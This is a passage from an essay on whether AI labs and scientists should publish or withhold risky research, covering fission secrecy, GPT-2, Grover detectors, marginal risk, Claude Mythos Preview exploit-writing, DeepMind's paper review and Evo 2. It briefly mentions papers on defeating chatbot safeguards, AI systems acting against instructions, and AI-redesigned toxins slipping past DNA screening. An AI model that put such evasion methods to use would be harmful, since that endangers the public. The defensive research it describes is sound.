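A second attempt to keep fission research out of print succeeded. When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans mostly continued. In the spring of 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed that American journals send possibly sensitive papers to a committee of scientists before printing them. The journals would eventually print any withheld papers with their original dates. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at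 Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. The editors cooperated voluntarily, and the Smyth Report described the arrangement as very successful at preventing publication.

Physicists withheld some important results in 1940. Columbia persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, abandoned carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thought that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But British physicists also regarded carbon as unpromising, so the secrecy may have misled allies as well as enemies. The system also came too late to stop a June 1940 paper that revealed the first step towards making plutonium, which its authors published because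 they had not noticed the connection with fission.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals and concluded from their absence that Western scientists were working on a bomb, according to a popular account, Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He wrote to Stalin, urging him to resume Soviet research. The Nuclear Museum also dates the letter to 1942. The Soviet Union had the expertise to act on his conclusion. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reported that a team from the research organisation RAND had studied Soviet papers from 1939 and 1940 and judged the country's nuclear physics to be as advanced as any other's.

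### Biologists in 1975 and 2012

American microbiologists agreed in mid-1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. Any laboratory with the technique could have carried on alone, but according to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing the research. This is the most successful of the precedents, but it is only loosely relevant to misuse. The scientists were mainly worried about accidents, and they paused their experiments rather than withholding results. The moratorium was also fairly easy to keep, since it lasted less than a year and led to a meeting where they could negotiate.

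Some people thought two studies in the early 2000s could help someone make biological weapons. Afterward, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such risks and seek outside advice. Their editors could now block a paper even when its authors saw no danger, although the authors could still submit it to a journal outside the group.

By 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a rough substitute for humans. That December, a US government advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the work. The recommendation was not binding, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference.

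In January 2012 leading flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause in this type of experiment, which they later extended to about a year. The plan to withhold details ended sooner. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, partly because nobody had a workable way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. The advisory board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice in March, and both papers had appeared in full by June. The journals had no system for restricted sharing ready when they needed one, which supports Crootof's argument for preparing before a serious case arises.

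### If only a few hold back

A laboratory that withholds its results can continue its research and still learn from everyone who publishes. Critics of restraint object that when a few laboratories hold back, they hand the lead to others. Fermi made a version of this argument in 1939, when he saw no point in withholding results after Joliot had begun to publish. Szilard replied that if Columbia kept withholding its results, Joliot would have to do the same, because Columbia could read his results while he could not read Columbia's.

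Bostrom gave another reason why a leader might hold back. A country far ahead in military technology may gain little safety by advancing faster, since its secrets may leak more quickly as the gap widens. Both sides would then reach more destructive weapons sooner. He suggested that the leader might advance only as fast as needed to keep an acceptable lead. This advice is little use to a laboratory only a few weeks ahead of its rivals.

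Holding back part of the research can also reduce misuse without stopping everyone, because some people lack the skill to fill in what is missing. But Hagendorff noted that free websites were letting anyone generate fake articles while large developers withheld their full models, and he expected the skill needed for misuse to keep falling.

These replies fit a physics laboratory better than an AI company. In 1940 nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, whereas an AI developer can put a paper or a set of weights online without asking any editor. The physicists mainly sacrificed credit, which a journal could protect by recording the date. Szilard thought even this was too much to ask of young researchers who were not yet established, and suggested paying them extra. A company that withholds a product can lose customers to a rival that sells a similar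 one, and recording the date would not protect it from that loss. AI companies would therefore find it easier to hold back if the same rule bound their competitors.

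## The case for publishing openly

Many researchers would oppose a rule of secrecy even if every AI company obeyed it, because they think withholding research greatly hinders honest people and does very little to stop determined attackers.

### Outsiders cannot check or repair what they cannot examine

Open publication lets other people test a claim. CNAS, a security think tank in Washington, wrote in 2019 that early leaders of machine learning deliberately made open publication the custom, partly for this reason. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), said that results in the field are hard to reproduce partly because researchers leave out their code, their data or the number of training runs they needed. If a model diagnoses disease, an error that nobody can find may endanger patients.

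When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, outsiders could not fully verify its results, VentureBeat noted in *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*. Reporters, including those at Axios, could still try the model. EFF, a digital-rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing up its claims and asked it to give academics the full model.

Supporters of openness also point to cryptography, where researchers publish their designs so that as many people as possible can look for weaknesses. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gave the example of the Data Encryption Standard, an American cipher whose examination led to the discovery of differential cryptanalysis, a general method of attacking ciphers. AI models have security flaws too, and many may go unnoticed without transparency. In model inversion, for example, an attacker reconstructs private training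 data by studying a model's answers.

But publication does not guarantee scrutiny. The same institute described a study that claimed a program could identify people's sexual orientation. Leading AI researchers thoroughly debunked it, yet it attracted wide media coverage. The institute thought readers are less likely to question a paper once a journal has approved it.

Finding a flaw also does not fix it in the copies people already use. Companies had built JBoss, server software, into dozens of products, often in versions that nobody had updated or could update. Open-weight models have the same problem, because a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. A developer can also let outsiders check a model without releasing it to everyone, as OpenAI did with its four research partners, though the developer then chooses who does the checking. The need for checking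 is therefore a strong argument for independent access but a weaker one for letting anyone download the weights.

Some supporters of restraint accept that it slows research. In Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018), Jack Clark of OpenAI said it "definitely" would, but called the trade-off worthwhile. He compared the alternative to ranking scientific progress above the stability of society.

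### Attackers can rebuild it anyway

OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that GPT-2 was a larger version of earlier work, so a capable team could probably copy it cheaply, and an attacker with money and skill did not have to wait for OpenAI to release it. This is consistent with Sam Bowman's objection to the partial release, which he told Axios felt like a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise".

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) reported in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that they spent about $10,000 collecting data for Grover, their fake-news generator, and about $25,000 training it for two weeks. They concluded that real attackers could easily do the same.

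That price would stop a bored teenager but not a government or a well-funded political campaign. OpenAI also drew the opposite conclusion from how easy GPT-2 was to replicate, telling Axios that this was why it had sounded the alarm. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, agreed with the critics about GPT-2 but thought the staged release might set a useful precedent.

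Strict rules might also drive risky research underground, where nobody would criticise it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute considered this unlikely, because researchers at universities and companies need recognised publications to advance their careers. That reasoning applies less well to people like Connor Leahy, the undergraduate who copied GPT-2 in his own time, and not at all to criminals.

The 2019 replications largely support the critics' view of GPT-2. They are weaker evidence about models that cost far more to train, because withholding such a model protects people until someone else can afford an equivalent. For these models, the critics' argument depends on how fast open models catch up.

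### Defenders need the same tools

The Grover team claimed, more surprisingly, that the best defence against a fake news generator is the generator itself. They tested this by adapting several language models to tell real articles from Grover's. They trained each detector on 5,000 real and 5,000 generated articles, then had it classify 8,000 new ones. The table gives the results for articles by the largest Grover, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Guessing would score 50%.

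| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% |

Much of the largest Grover model's lead comes from its size. Among models of roughly equal size, Grover beat GPT-2 by about 9 percentage points and BERT, a Google model designed to analyse text rather than write it, by about 11. The team had adapted BERT to news articles, so unfamiliarity with news doesn't explain its low score.

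Zellers and colleagues thought Grover's text was best detected by another version of Grover because of how the model selects words. With nucleus sampling, Grover picks only from a group of likely words, for instance those covering 96% of the probability. Human writers sometimes use a word outside that group. If each human word independently has a 96% chance of falling inside it, a 100-word passage has about a 2% chance (0.96^100) of staying inside throughout, whereas Grover's text always does. A detector can therefore recognise Grover's text by its lack of unlikely words, but it has to estimate which words Grover would exclude, and another version of Grover does that best.

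The team also tested how well detectors work when defenders have caught only a few examples of an attacker's text. A detector trained on little besides those examples did hardly better than guessing. When trained on 16 to 256 examples plus thousands of articles from a smaller Grover, it was right about 78% of the time. This is good evidence that defenders benefit from having a similar generator before an attack begins. The team wrote that the "release of generators is critical", and wanted websites to scan news articles automatically, much as YouTube scans videos, with people checking the results.

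In OpenAI's report, Solaiman and colleagues reported that RoBERTa, which is not built to write text, was consistently better at detecting GPT-2's output than a version of GPT-2 with equivalent capacity. They called this partly contrary to the Grover result and suggested that a model that reads a passage in both directions can search more freely for clues than one that reads only left to right. If so, defenders don't need to use the generator as their detector.

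The two results are not directly comparable, because the teams used different generators and different kinds of text. They are also compatible with a compromise in which a lab publishes samples of a model's output but withholds the model. OpenAI trained its detector on such samples from GPT-2, which only someone with access to the model could produce. Samples from a similar model may also be enough to train a detector. A Grover detector trained on Grover's articles identified news stories by the full GPT-2 with 96% accuracy. Still, samples published in advance can't cover every way an attacker might later alter a model.

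Solaiman and colleagues objected that releasing a generator also enables misuse, and that no defence is impenetrable. When Grover rewrote human-written propaganda, for example, readers' average rating of its trustworthiness rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. An attacker can use a generator the day it is released, but a detector doesn't protect anyone until a website installs it.

Salesforce released every trained version of its language model CTRL while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* compared the decision to information security, where researchers need access to dangerous tools to guard against them. Richard Socher, who led the company's research, helped create the model.

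Salesforce's review of possible misuse led it to release its model, though the same kind of review might lead another laboratory to withhold one. *CTRL* (2019), the paper on the model, reports that the team held an exercise to imagine malicious uses. The team also consulted outside members of the company's ethics council and the Partnership on AI, a group that brings companies and non-profits together. With the model, they published a code of conduct, some of the questions they had debated, and an address where users could report what they were doing with it.

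These safeguards depended on goodwill, since a spammer could ignore the code and was unlikely to write in. CTRL could also estimate which kinds of website a passage most resembled, and Salesforce hoped this would help people analyse generated text. This possible defensive use was fragile, because small changes in punctuation could alter the results. The top three sources for "Global warming is a lie" included a conspiracy forum when the sentence ended with a full stop, but not when the full stop was removed.

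The public may also defend itself better when everyone has the tool. Hugh Zhang made a related case in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, arguing that suppressing access suits only some dangerous technologies and comparing GPT-2 with Photoshop. People who know that anyone can fake a photograph are harder to fool with one. The comparison is weaker for volume, because a text generator can produce thousands of messages without the work Photoshop requires for each picture, and even a sceptical public has to sort through them.

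### A few firms would hold the power

Whoever controls a hosted model decides who may use it, at what price and for how long. Supporters of open weights can cite the Fable 5 shutdown of June 2026, which would not have interrupted work at a hospital or small software company running an open-weight model.

Restricted access can also favour companies that are already strong. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April, it named eleven partners. Ten were businesses, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and the other was the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations received access, according to The Decoder. These organisations could find flaws in their software with a model that smaller competitors couldn't use.

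Open release also lets people find uses that the developer had not planned. After OpenAI published the smaller versions of GPT-2, outsiders used them to correct grammar, complete computer code, write poetry and run games. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that this variety made OpenAI more confident about releasing the larger versions.

*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, The Gradient's reply to Zhang, challenged the belief that access to AI is good in itself. It argued that whether people use AI to benefit humanity matters more. Giving everyone a harmful capability spreads power, but some of it goes to swindlers.

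Open weights also spread less power than they seem to, because most people who download a model could not afford to train its successor. Users who came to depend on Meta's openly released LLaMA models also depended on Meta to keep releasing new ones openly. Open weights do protect users from losing what they already have, so the June shutdown is better evidence for them than a general promise to democratise AI.

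Publication rules can exclude people in ways other than secrecy. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute warned that stricter rules could harm new researchers in countries where AI research is just beginning, because they may not know what reviewers expect. Large companies can hire people to deal with such rules.

### Marginal risk

Most of these disputes are about what would happen if a developer withheld its work. The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm if the developer releases the model minus the expected harm if it doesn't, when attackers would still have other models, search engines, and their own skill. A dangerous model can therefore have a low marginal risk, just as one more shop selling kitchen knives adds little to the risk of stabbings.

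How much a new model helps someone misuse it depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose a scammer needs 100 hours to write a thousand convincing messages by hand, 20 hours with a model that anyone can download, and 15 hours with a new model. The new model's developer can report a saving of 5 hours to support publishing it, or 85 hours to support withholding it. If the downloadable model will stay available, 5 hours is the right figure for deciding whether to publish.

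But small steps add up, as with the successive sizes of GPT-2. Once the new model is public, the next developer will use 15 hours as the baseline and release a model that cuts the work to 10, and another will then release one that cuts it to 5. Each developer can truthfully report a saving of 5 hours, though together the three releases have cut the swindler's work from 20 hours to 5.

If a developer releases a model now and a rival would have published an equal one in six months, the release gives swindlers a six-month advantage and adds nothing afterwards. A developer who expects to be copied can use this to argue for publishing, since the harm will come anyway, or for waiting, since six months may be enough for defenders to prepare. Choosing between them requires an estimate of what defenders would do with the time.

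OpenAI relied on similar reasoning when it released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, since comparable models were already public. Anthropic's 2026 figures suggested that its Mythos Preview model would add to what attackers could already do. Its engineers asked models to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, for known flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, according to The Decoder. But this compares Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's own previous model. The marginal risk would be smaller if another company's public model, or a skilled criminal using Opus 4.6, could already do nearly as well.

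When a similar model is already public, a release adds less benefit as well as less harm, but people who use this test often apply it only to harm. Honest users gain little from a second text generator that is much like the first. A low marginal risk therefore justifies publication only if the developer can show that the added benefit is larger.

### Safety as publicity

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful it is. Many researchers suspected OpenAI of doing this with GPT-2. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, called the decision to withhold the model a publicity stunt. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, listed academic critics' complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract attention.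 Anima Anandkumar told Axios that the field was "still very far away from the risks".

OpenAI replied that it was worried about misuse and was experimenting with responsible disclosure. The publicity did little to help serious debate. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* complained that coverage immediately focused on the decision to withhold the model, and that researchers ended up arguing about the coverage.

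The Decoder compared that episode with Claude Mythos Preview and judged Anthropic's evidence much more concrete. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, although an automated testing tool had run the faulty line five million times. Programmers can check individual flaws like these for themselves more easily than they can check the total or the Firefox results.

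Some outsiders had noticed a similar change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said AI-written security reports had been so obviously wrong they were almost funny, until about a month earlier, when "the world switched". His account makes it harder to dismiss Anthropic's warning as marketing. But the reports came from people already using AI tools, so his account also suggests that withholding one model would not keep this kind of ability from attackers.

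The suspicion returned in 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower AI development, arguing that the technology was moving too fast for anyone to keep it safe. Their fears were largely about AI systems acting against instructions, but their call raised the same question of motive. *Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?* (Tangermann, 2026) collected the sceptics' explanations. The journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols thought the big American companies might hope to keep smaller domestic rivals from catching up, and that OpenAI could save money on research. The writer Cory Doctorow thought the industry and the press might be exaggerating the danger of recent hacks by AI agents.

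The theory about rivals makes sense only if the rivals have to slow down too. A company that pauses alone could still be doing so to save money, though it would risk losing future sales. Neither theory easily explains why Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10%. Someone who leaves a company and criticises it publicly has little reason to advertise its products, though he may still be wrong about the danger.

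### Safety as a cover for secrecy

A company may also cite safety to hide something that would help its competitors or embarrass it. OpenAI's mixed reasons for withholding details of GPT-4 left it open to this suspicion.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute warned that if the people deciding whether to publish a paper have ties to investors in a popular model, they could cite responsible release to suppress a finding that the model is dangerous, without being held liable for censorship. They might be partly right, since a paper explaining how to extract private data from a model could help both its users and thieves. The institute also feared that reviewers would exaggerate the harms of work by researchers from marginalised groups, and that suppression would encourage others to recreate the systems secretly, without safeguards.

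The institute wanted stricter publication rules and proposed that reviewers score each of a paper's risks. Every type of risk would have a fixed weight, which reviewers would multiply by a likelihood from 0 to 5. Each reviewer would add up the scores, and a paper whose average total exceeded a set limit would face rejection, outside review or tighter conditions.

To prevent abuse, publishers would keep a public list of rejected papers and the reasons, and authors who suspected discrimination could appeal to a second committee. Outsiders could then notice, for instance, that a journal kept rejecting criticism of one company. But the list might also attract attackers, who could learn what to look for from a title and a reason such as "describes a cheap way to disable content filters". Publishers could reduce this danger by listing only general categories of risk and letting an independent committee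 read the papers in private.

### Telling a motive from a pretext

A company's motive does not settle whether its decision was right. The company may want attention and still have built a dangerous model, or it may sincerely withhold a harmless one. But motive affects how far outsiders should trust claims they can't check, and some kinds of evidence would help them judge that motive.

A company has less room to invent a reason for withholding a model if it publishes in advance the test result that would lead it to do so, and an independent group then runs the test. Outsiders can also judge whether the stated danger fits what the company hides. Fear of hacking is a plausible reason to withhold the weights of a model that writes exploits, but not to withhold the amount of electricity used to train it.

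Who gets access is also evidence of why a company restricts a model. A company worried about misuse could still let qualified critics study the model and publish unflattering results, as long as they left out instructions for attackers. If the company gives access only to customers and friendly researchers, publicity or commercial secrecy becomes a more likely motive.

Giving up income is stronger evidence of sincerity than issuing a warning, but a company can restrict access without giving up much. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage to its Mythos programme and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also planned to charge partners once the free usage ran out. The programme therefore both contributed to security and helped Anthropic win large customers, and its cost alone cannot show which purpose mattered more.

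Finally, a company should lift a restriction when the reason for it no longer applies. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, and gave the full model away instead of selling access to it, which is good evidence that the company was not protecting a product. The release does not rebut the charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity, because the headlines had appeared nine months earlier.

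## How laboratories decide which research to publish

Companies usually use an internal review to decide which papers, methods and data their researchers may publish. In this review, someone other than the authors reads a draft before it leaves the company.

### Review inside companies

Publication reviews have no standard form. According to the Partnership on AI, they range from a checklist filled in by one researcher to a process with several stages and many participants. University ethics boards also review research, but they protect participants in experiments and usually meet before the work starts. Publication reviews happen near the end of the work, and reviewers consider what strangers could do with the results.

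Authors know their work best, but few are trained to assess risk, and they want to publish. The Partnership on AI therefore suggested a pool of outside advisers, such as security experts, social scientists and representatives of the groups a technology might affect. They would sign non-disclosure agreements so that a company could consult them without its plans reaching competitors. Reviewers have the opposite bias, since they may be tempted to refuse a harmless paper to be safe.

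A slow review also encourages researchers to avoid it. The Partnership on AI proposes sorting drafts quickly, letting low-risk papers through and reading only the rest with care. This saves time, but if the sorting relies on a form authors fill in, a careless author can tick "no obvious misuse" and the paper will miss the careful review.

In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had asked its researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on sensitive topics, such as analysing faces or sorting people by race or political affiliation. Reuters also reported that Google had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. Lawyers and press officers can anticipate lawsuits and bad publicity, but they have no special knowledge of how criminals could misuse a method.

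On 1 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, had made its review of papers stricter. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to the summary of the report in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), researchers now needed several approvals, and some papers had to wait six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers blocked other papers altogether, including comparisons that made Gemini, Google's family of models, look bad and papers with sensitive information about Gemini.

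DeepMind also blocked some papers on weaknesses in other companies' models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* names OpenAI's models among them. ITdaily reports that DeepMind blocked such papers because it did not want to appear hostile. A reviewer could also have a good safety reason to delay such a paper, because describing how to defeat a chatbot's safeguards helps attackers until the developer repairs them. But blocking the paper protects users only if someone also tells the other company about the flaw.

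DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, another Google laboratory. "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now," a current DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times*, as quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. The Transformer is the design on which most language models now rely.

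All these accounts come from one newspaper article with unnamed sources, some of whom had left DeepMind because of the restrictions. DeepMind's admission makes the main claim credible, but not every detail. The scientists described commercial secrecy, and none of the accounts includes an example of a paper that DeepMind withheld because it feared misuse.

Strict review can also drive researchers away from a company. One scientist called a ban on publishing a "career killer", and ITdaily reports that some people left because of it. The Partnership on AI had foreseen a similar problem, that a talented young researcher might choose an employer with no review at all. If that happens often, careful laboratories will lose staff to less careful ones.

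### Mathematical proofs from an unreleased model

OpenAI made two unusual disclosures in late 2026. In October it published hundreds of mathematical results but withheld the model that produced them, and in November it published measurements of its models' quality without explaining how it had built the models.

OpenAI began training the mathematical model on 28 August. By 21 September it had claimed, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. OpenAI said the model had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize. It did not identify the other problems or say when it would publish the solutions, and mathematicians complained that they had nothing to check.

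OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

On 29 September, AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other mathematicians cannot use, and advised those that continued on how to release the results. OpenAI followed only part of this advice when it published 722 manuscripts on 6 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results.

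| AGMAI's advice | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Defended the tests as a way to develop tools for science |
| Name the model and publish the prompts | Published neither |
| Publish a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Published 10 summaries |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Gave estimates of computing, but no specific times for individual problems |
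| Have a computer check the proofs where possible | Did this for many of them |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the number of problems attempted |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, while looking for alternatives |

The table draws on OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

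Proofs suit this kind of release better than most research does, because a mathematician can check a proof without the model that wrote it. OpenAI also translated many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. People still have to confirm that the Lean version states the problem they care about.

Outsiders can't check how the model found the proofs. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to Engadget, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. International Business Times reports that the advisory group had not endorsed the results, which fits the group's own description of its job, though Engadget's readers might think the group had confirmed them.

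The number of attempts helps readers judge the model, because a list of successes omits the failures. According to International Business Times, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Dividing 372 by 4,000 (about 9%) does not give the model's success rate, because one family may answer several problems and OpenAI may have left out correct but minor results.

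Errors appeared at once. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign in an argument and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The three withdrawn manuscripts are a small share of the 722, but one day was far too short for anyone to check the rest.

The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, objected to the whole release. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the association saw publishing over 700 files at once as a demonstration of power, not scholarship. Even mathematicians who welcome AI now have to find time to check the manuscripts. AGMAI wanted AI companies to pay for some of the checking through independent institutions, and OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences.

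Fear of misuse played little visible part in any of this. OpenAI said its September discussions were about how to prepare mathematicians for rapid progress. But mathematics can be dual use. For example, a fast way to factor very large numbers would break much of the encryption that protects bank payments. A company that publishes proofs in bulk therefore needs someone to check them for such a result before publication.

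### OpenAI's figures on its own progress

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, the date given in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The essay gives internal scores for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, data that AI companies usually treat as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

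The scores measure pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). OpenAI takes the probability *p* assigned to the token that actually came next and averages −log *p* over a text that the model has not trained on. This average is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a score of 0.99 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens is about 37%, and a score of 0.76 means it is about 47%.

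GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki wrote that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, which seems to refer to the results OpenAI had started to announce in September. He expected further major abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, but did not know what they would be.

Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this commercial concern. He wanted developers to agree on a score that none of them would exceed until they had better ways to monitor AI behaviour. They could not negotiate such a limit if every company hid where it stood.

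The disclosure gives little practical help to someone planning misuse, since a score contains no instructions for building a model. It might still encourage a race, because a rival who reads that important abilities may appear at around 0.70 has a new reason to reach that score first.

Outsiders can't check the scores the way they can check a proof, because OpenAI measured them on its own private code. Pachocki acknowledged that other companies use different test data. He added that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, greatly improves a model without lowering its score. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief has similar doubts about comparing laboratories.

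How a program splits text into tokens also affects the score. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so a model can score worse per token even if it predicts the text equally well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change in how text was split between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Companies could avoid this problem by calculating the score per character, but they would still have to agree on a test text that nobody had trained on and have someone independent run the test.

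### Leaving out the dangerous part in biology

Biologists have tried partial publication, in which they publish nearly everything but remove the part that would help an attacker most. How well this works depends on whether an attacker can get the missing part elsewhere.

In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the living world. Evo 2 predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence as a language model predicts the next word, so it can also write new sequences. The developers published the weights, code and training data, but they excluded from that data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants. As a result, Evo 2 was poor at predicting those viruses' sequences.

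Leaving virus sequences out of a model's training data is a stronger safeguard than a filter that refuses certain requests, because a user with the weights can remove a filter but can't recover knowledge the model never had. The user can still add that knowledge through further training, and many of the missing sequences are in public databases. In a 2025 test of this weakness, James Black and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller version of Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. Better prediction is far from designing a working virus, but the test shows that leaving out data only delays someone with the skill to put it back. Leaving out the data also makes the model less useful to people who study those viruses in order to treat disease.

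Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, describes how a Microsoft-led team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz used AI tools to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins. The redesigns changed many of each protein's building blocks but were meant to preserve its structure, and the screening software missed many of them. The team worked entirely on computers and did not make the proteins.

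The Microsoft researchers told the makers of the software before they told the public. Once updated, the software caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. In computer security, too, the finder of a flaw usually warns the software's maker first. The Microsoft team could do this because only a few people needed to be told, and they could repair the fault. The Partnership on AI had pointed out that AI researchers often have nobody to warn. Realistic fake video, for instance, exploits a weakness in human eyesight.

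The published paper explains the problem and the general method, but the authors withheld the redesigned sequences and some of the code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit separate from Microsoft, holds this material. Scientists who want it must apply, and IBBIS checks who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. It grants access in tiers, with stricter conditions for more sensitive material.

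The journals that handled the bird flu papers in 2012 had no such arrangement and eventually published them in full. IBBIS also has no paper to promote or product to protect, so its refusals should be easier to trust than the authors'. But it cannot retrieve a file that an approved scientist passes on. The paper is also an attention hazard, because it showed readers of *Science* that AI redesign could get past the screening.

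### What conferences ask

A conference can set one rule for everyone who wants to present there, whereas a company's review applies only to its own staff. In March 2018, Brent Hecht of Northwestern University and colleagues proposed such a rule for computer science. Authors would have to describe the likely harms of their work as well as its benefits. Reviewers could reject a paper if this description was incomplete, but would not reject one merely because its harms looked larger than its benefits.

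NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, adopted part of this idea in 2020 by requiring a "broader impact" statement with every paper and having ethics advisers examine papers that raised concerns. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports that the conference rejected four papers on ethical grounds.

Two groups later studied the statements. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) sorted a sample by theme and found recurring subjects such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. They also compared how specific the authors were and how much uncertainty they expressed. Ashurst and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that authors needed better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion of what the conference expected. Neither study could show whether writing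 a statement had led anyone to change or abandon a project, since an author can describe a risk well and publish the work anyway.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist. In the 2025 version, authors had to say whether their paper discussed possible harms and whether they had put safeguards in place before releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. They could answer no if they explained why, but the conference rejected papers submitted without a checklist. ICML, another leading conference, required an impact statement in 2025, but authors who thought that none of the consequences needed special mention could meet the requirement by copying a sentence the conference provided.

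Conferences also have limited control over release, because many researchers put a paper online before they submit it, and a company may never submit its paper at all. Rejecting a paper that is already online denies its authors some prestige but does not keep anyone from learning the method.

### The Partnership on AI's six recommendations

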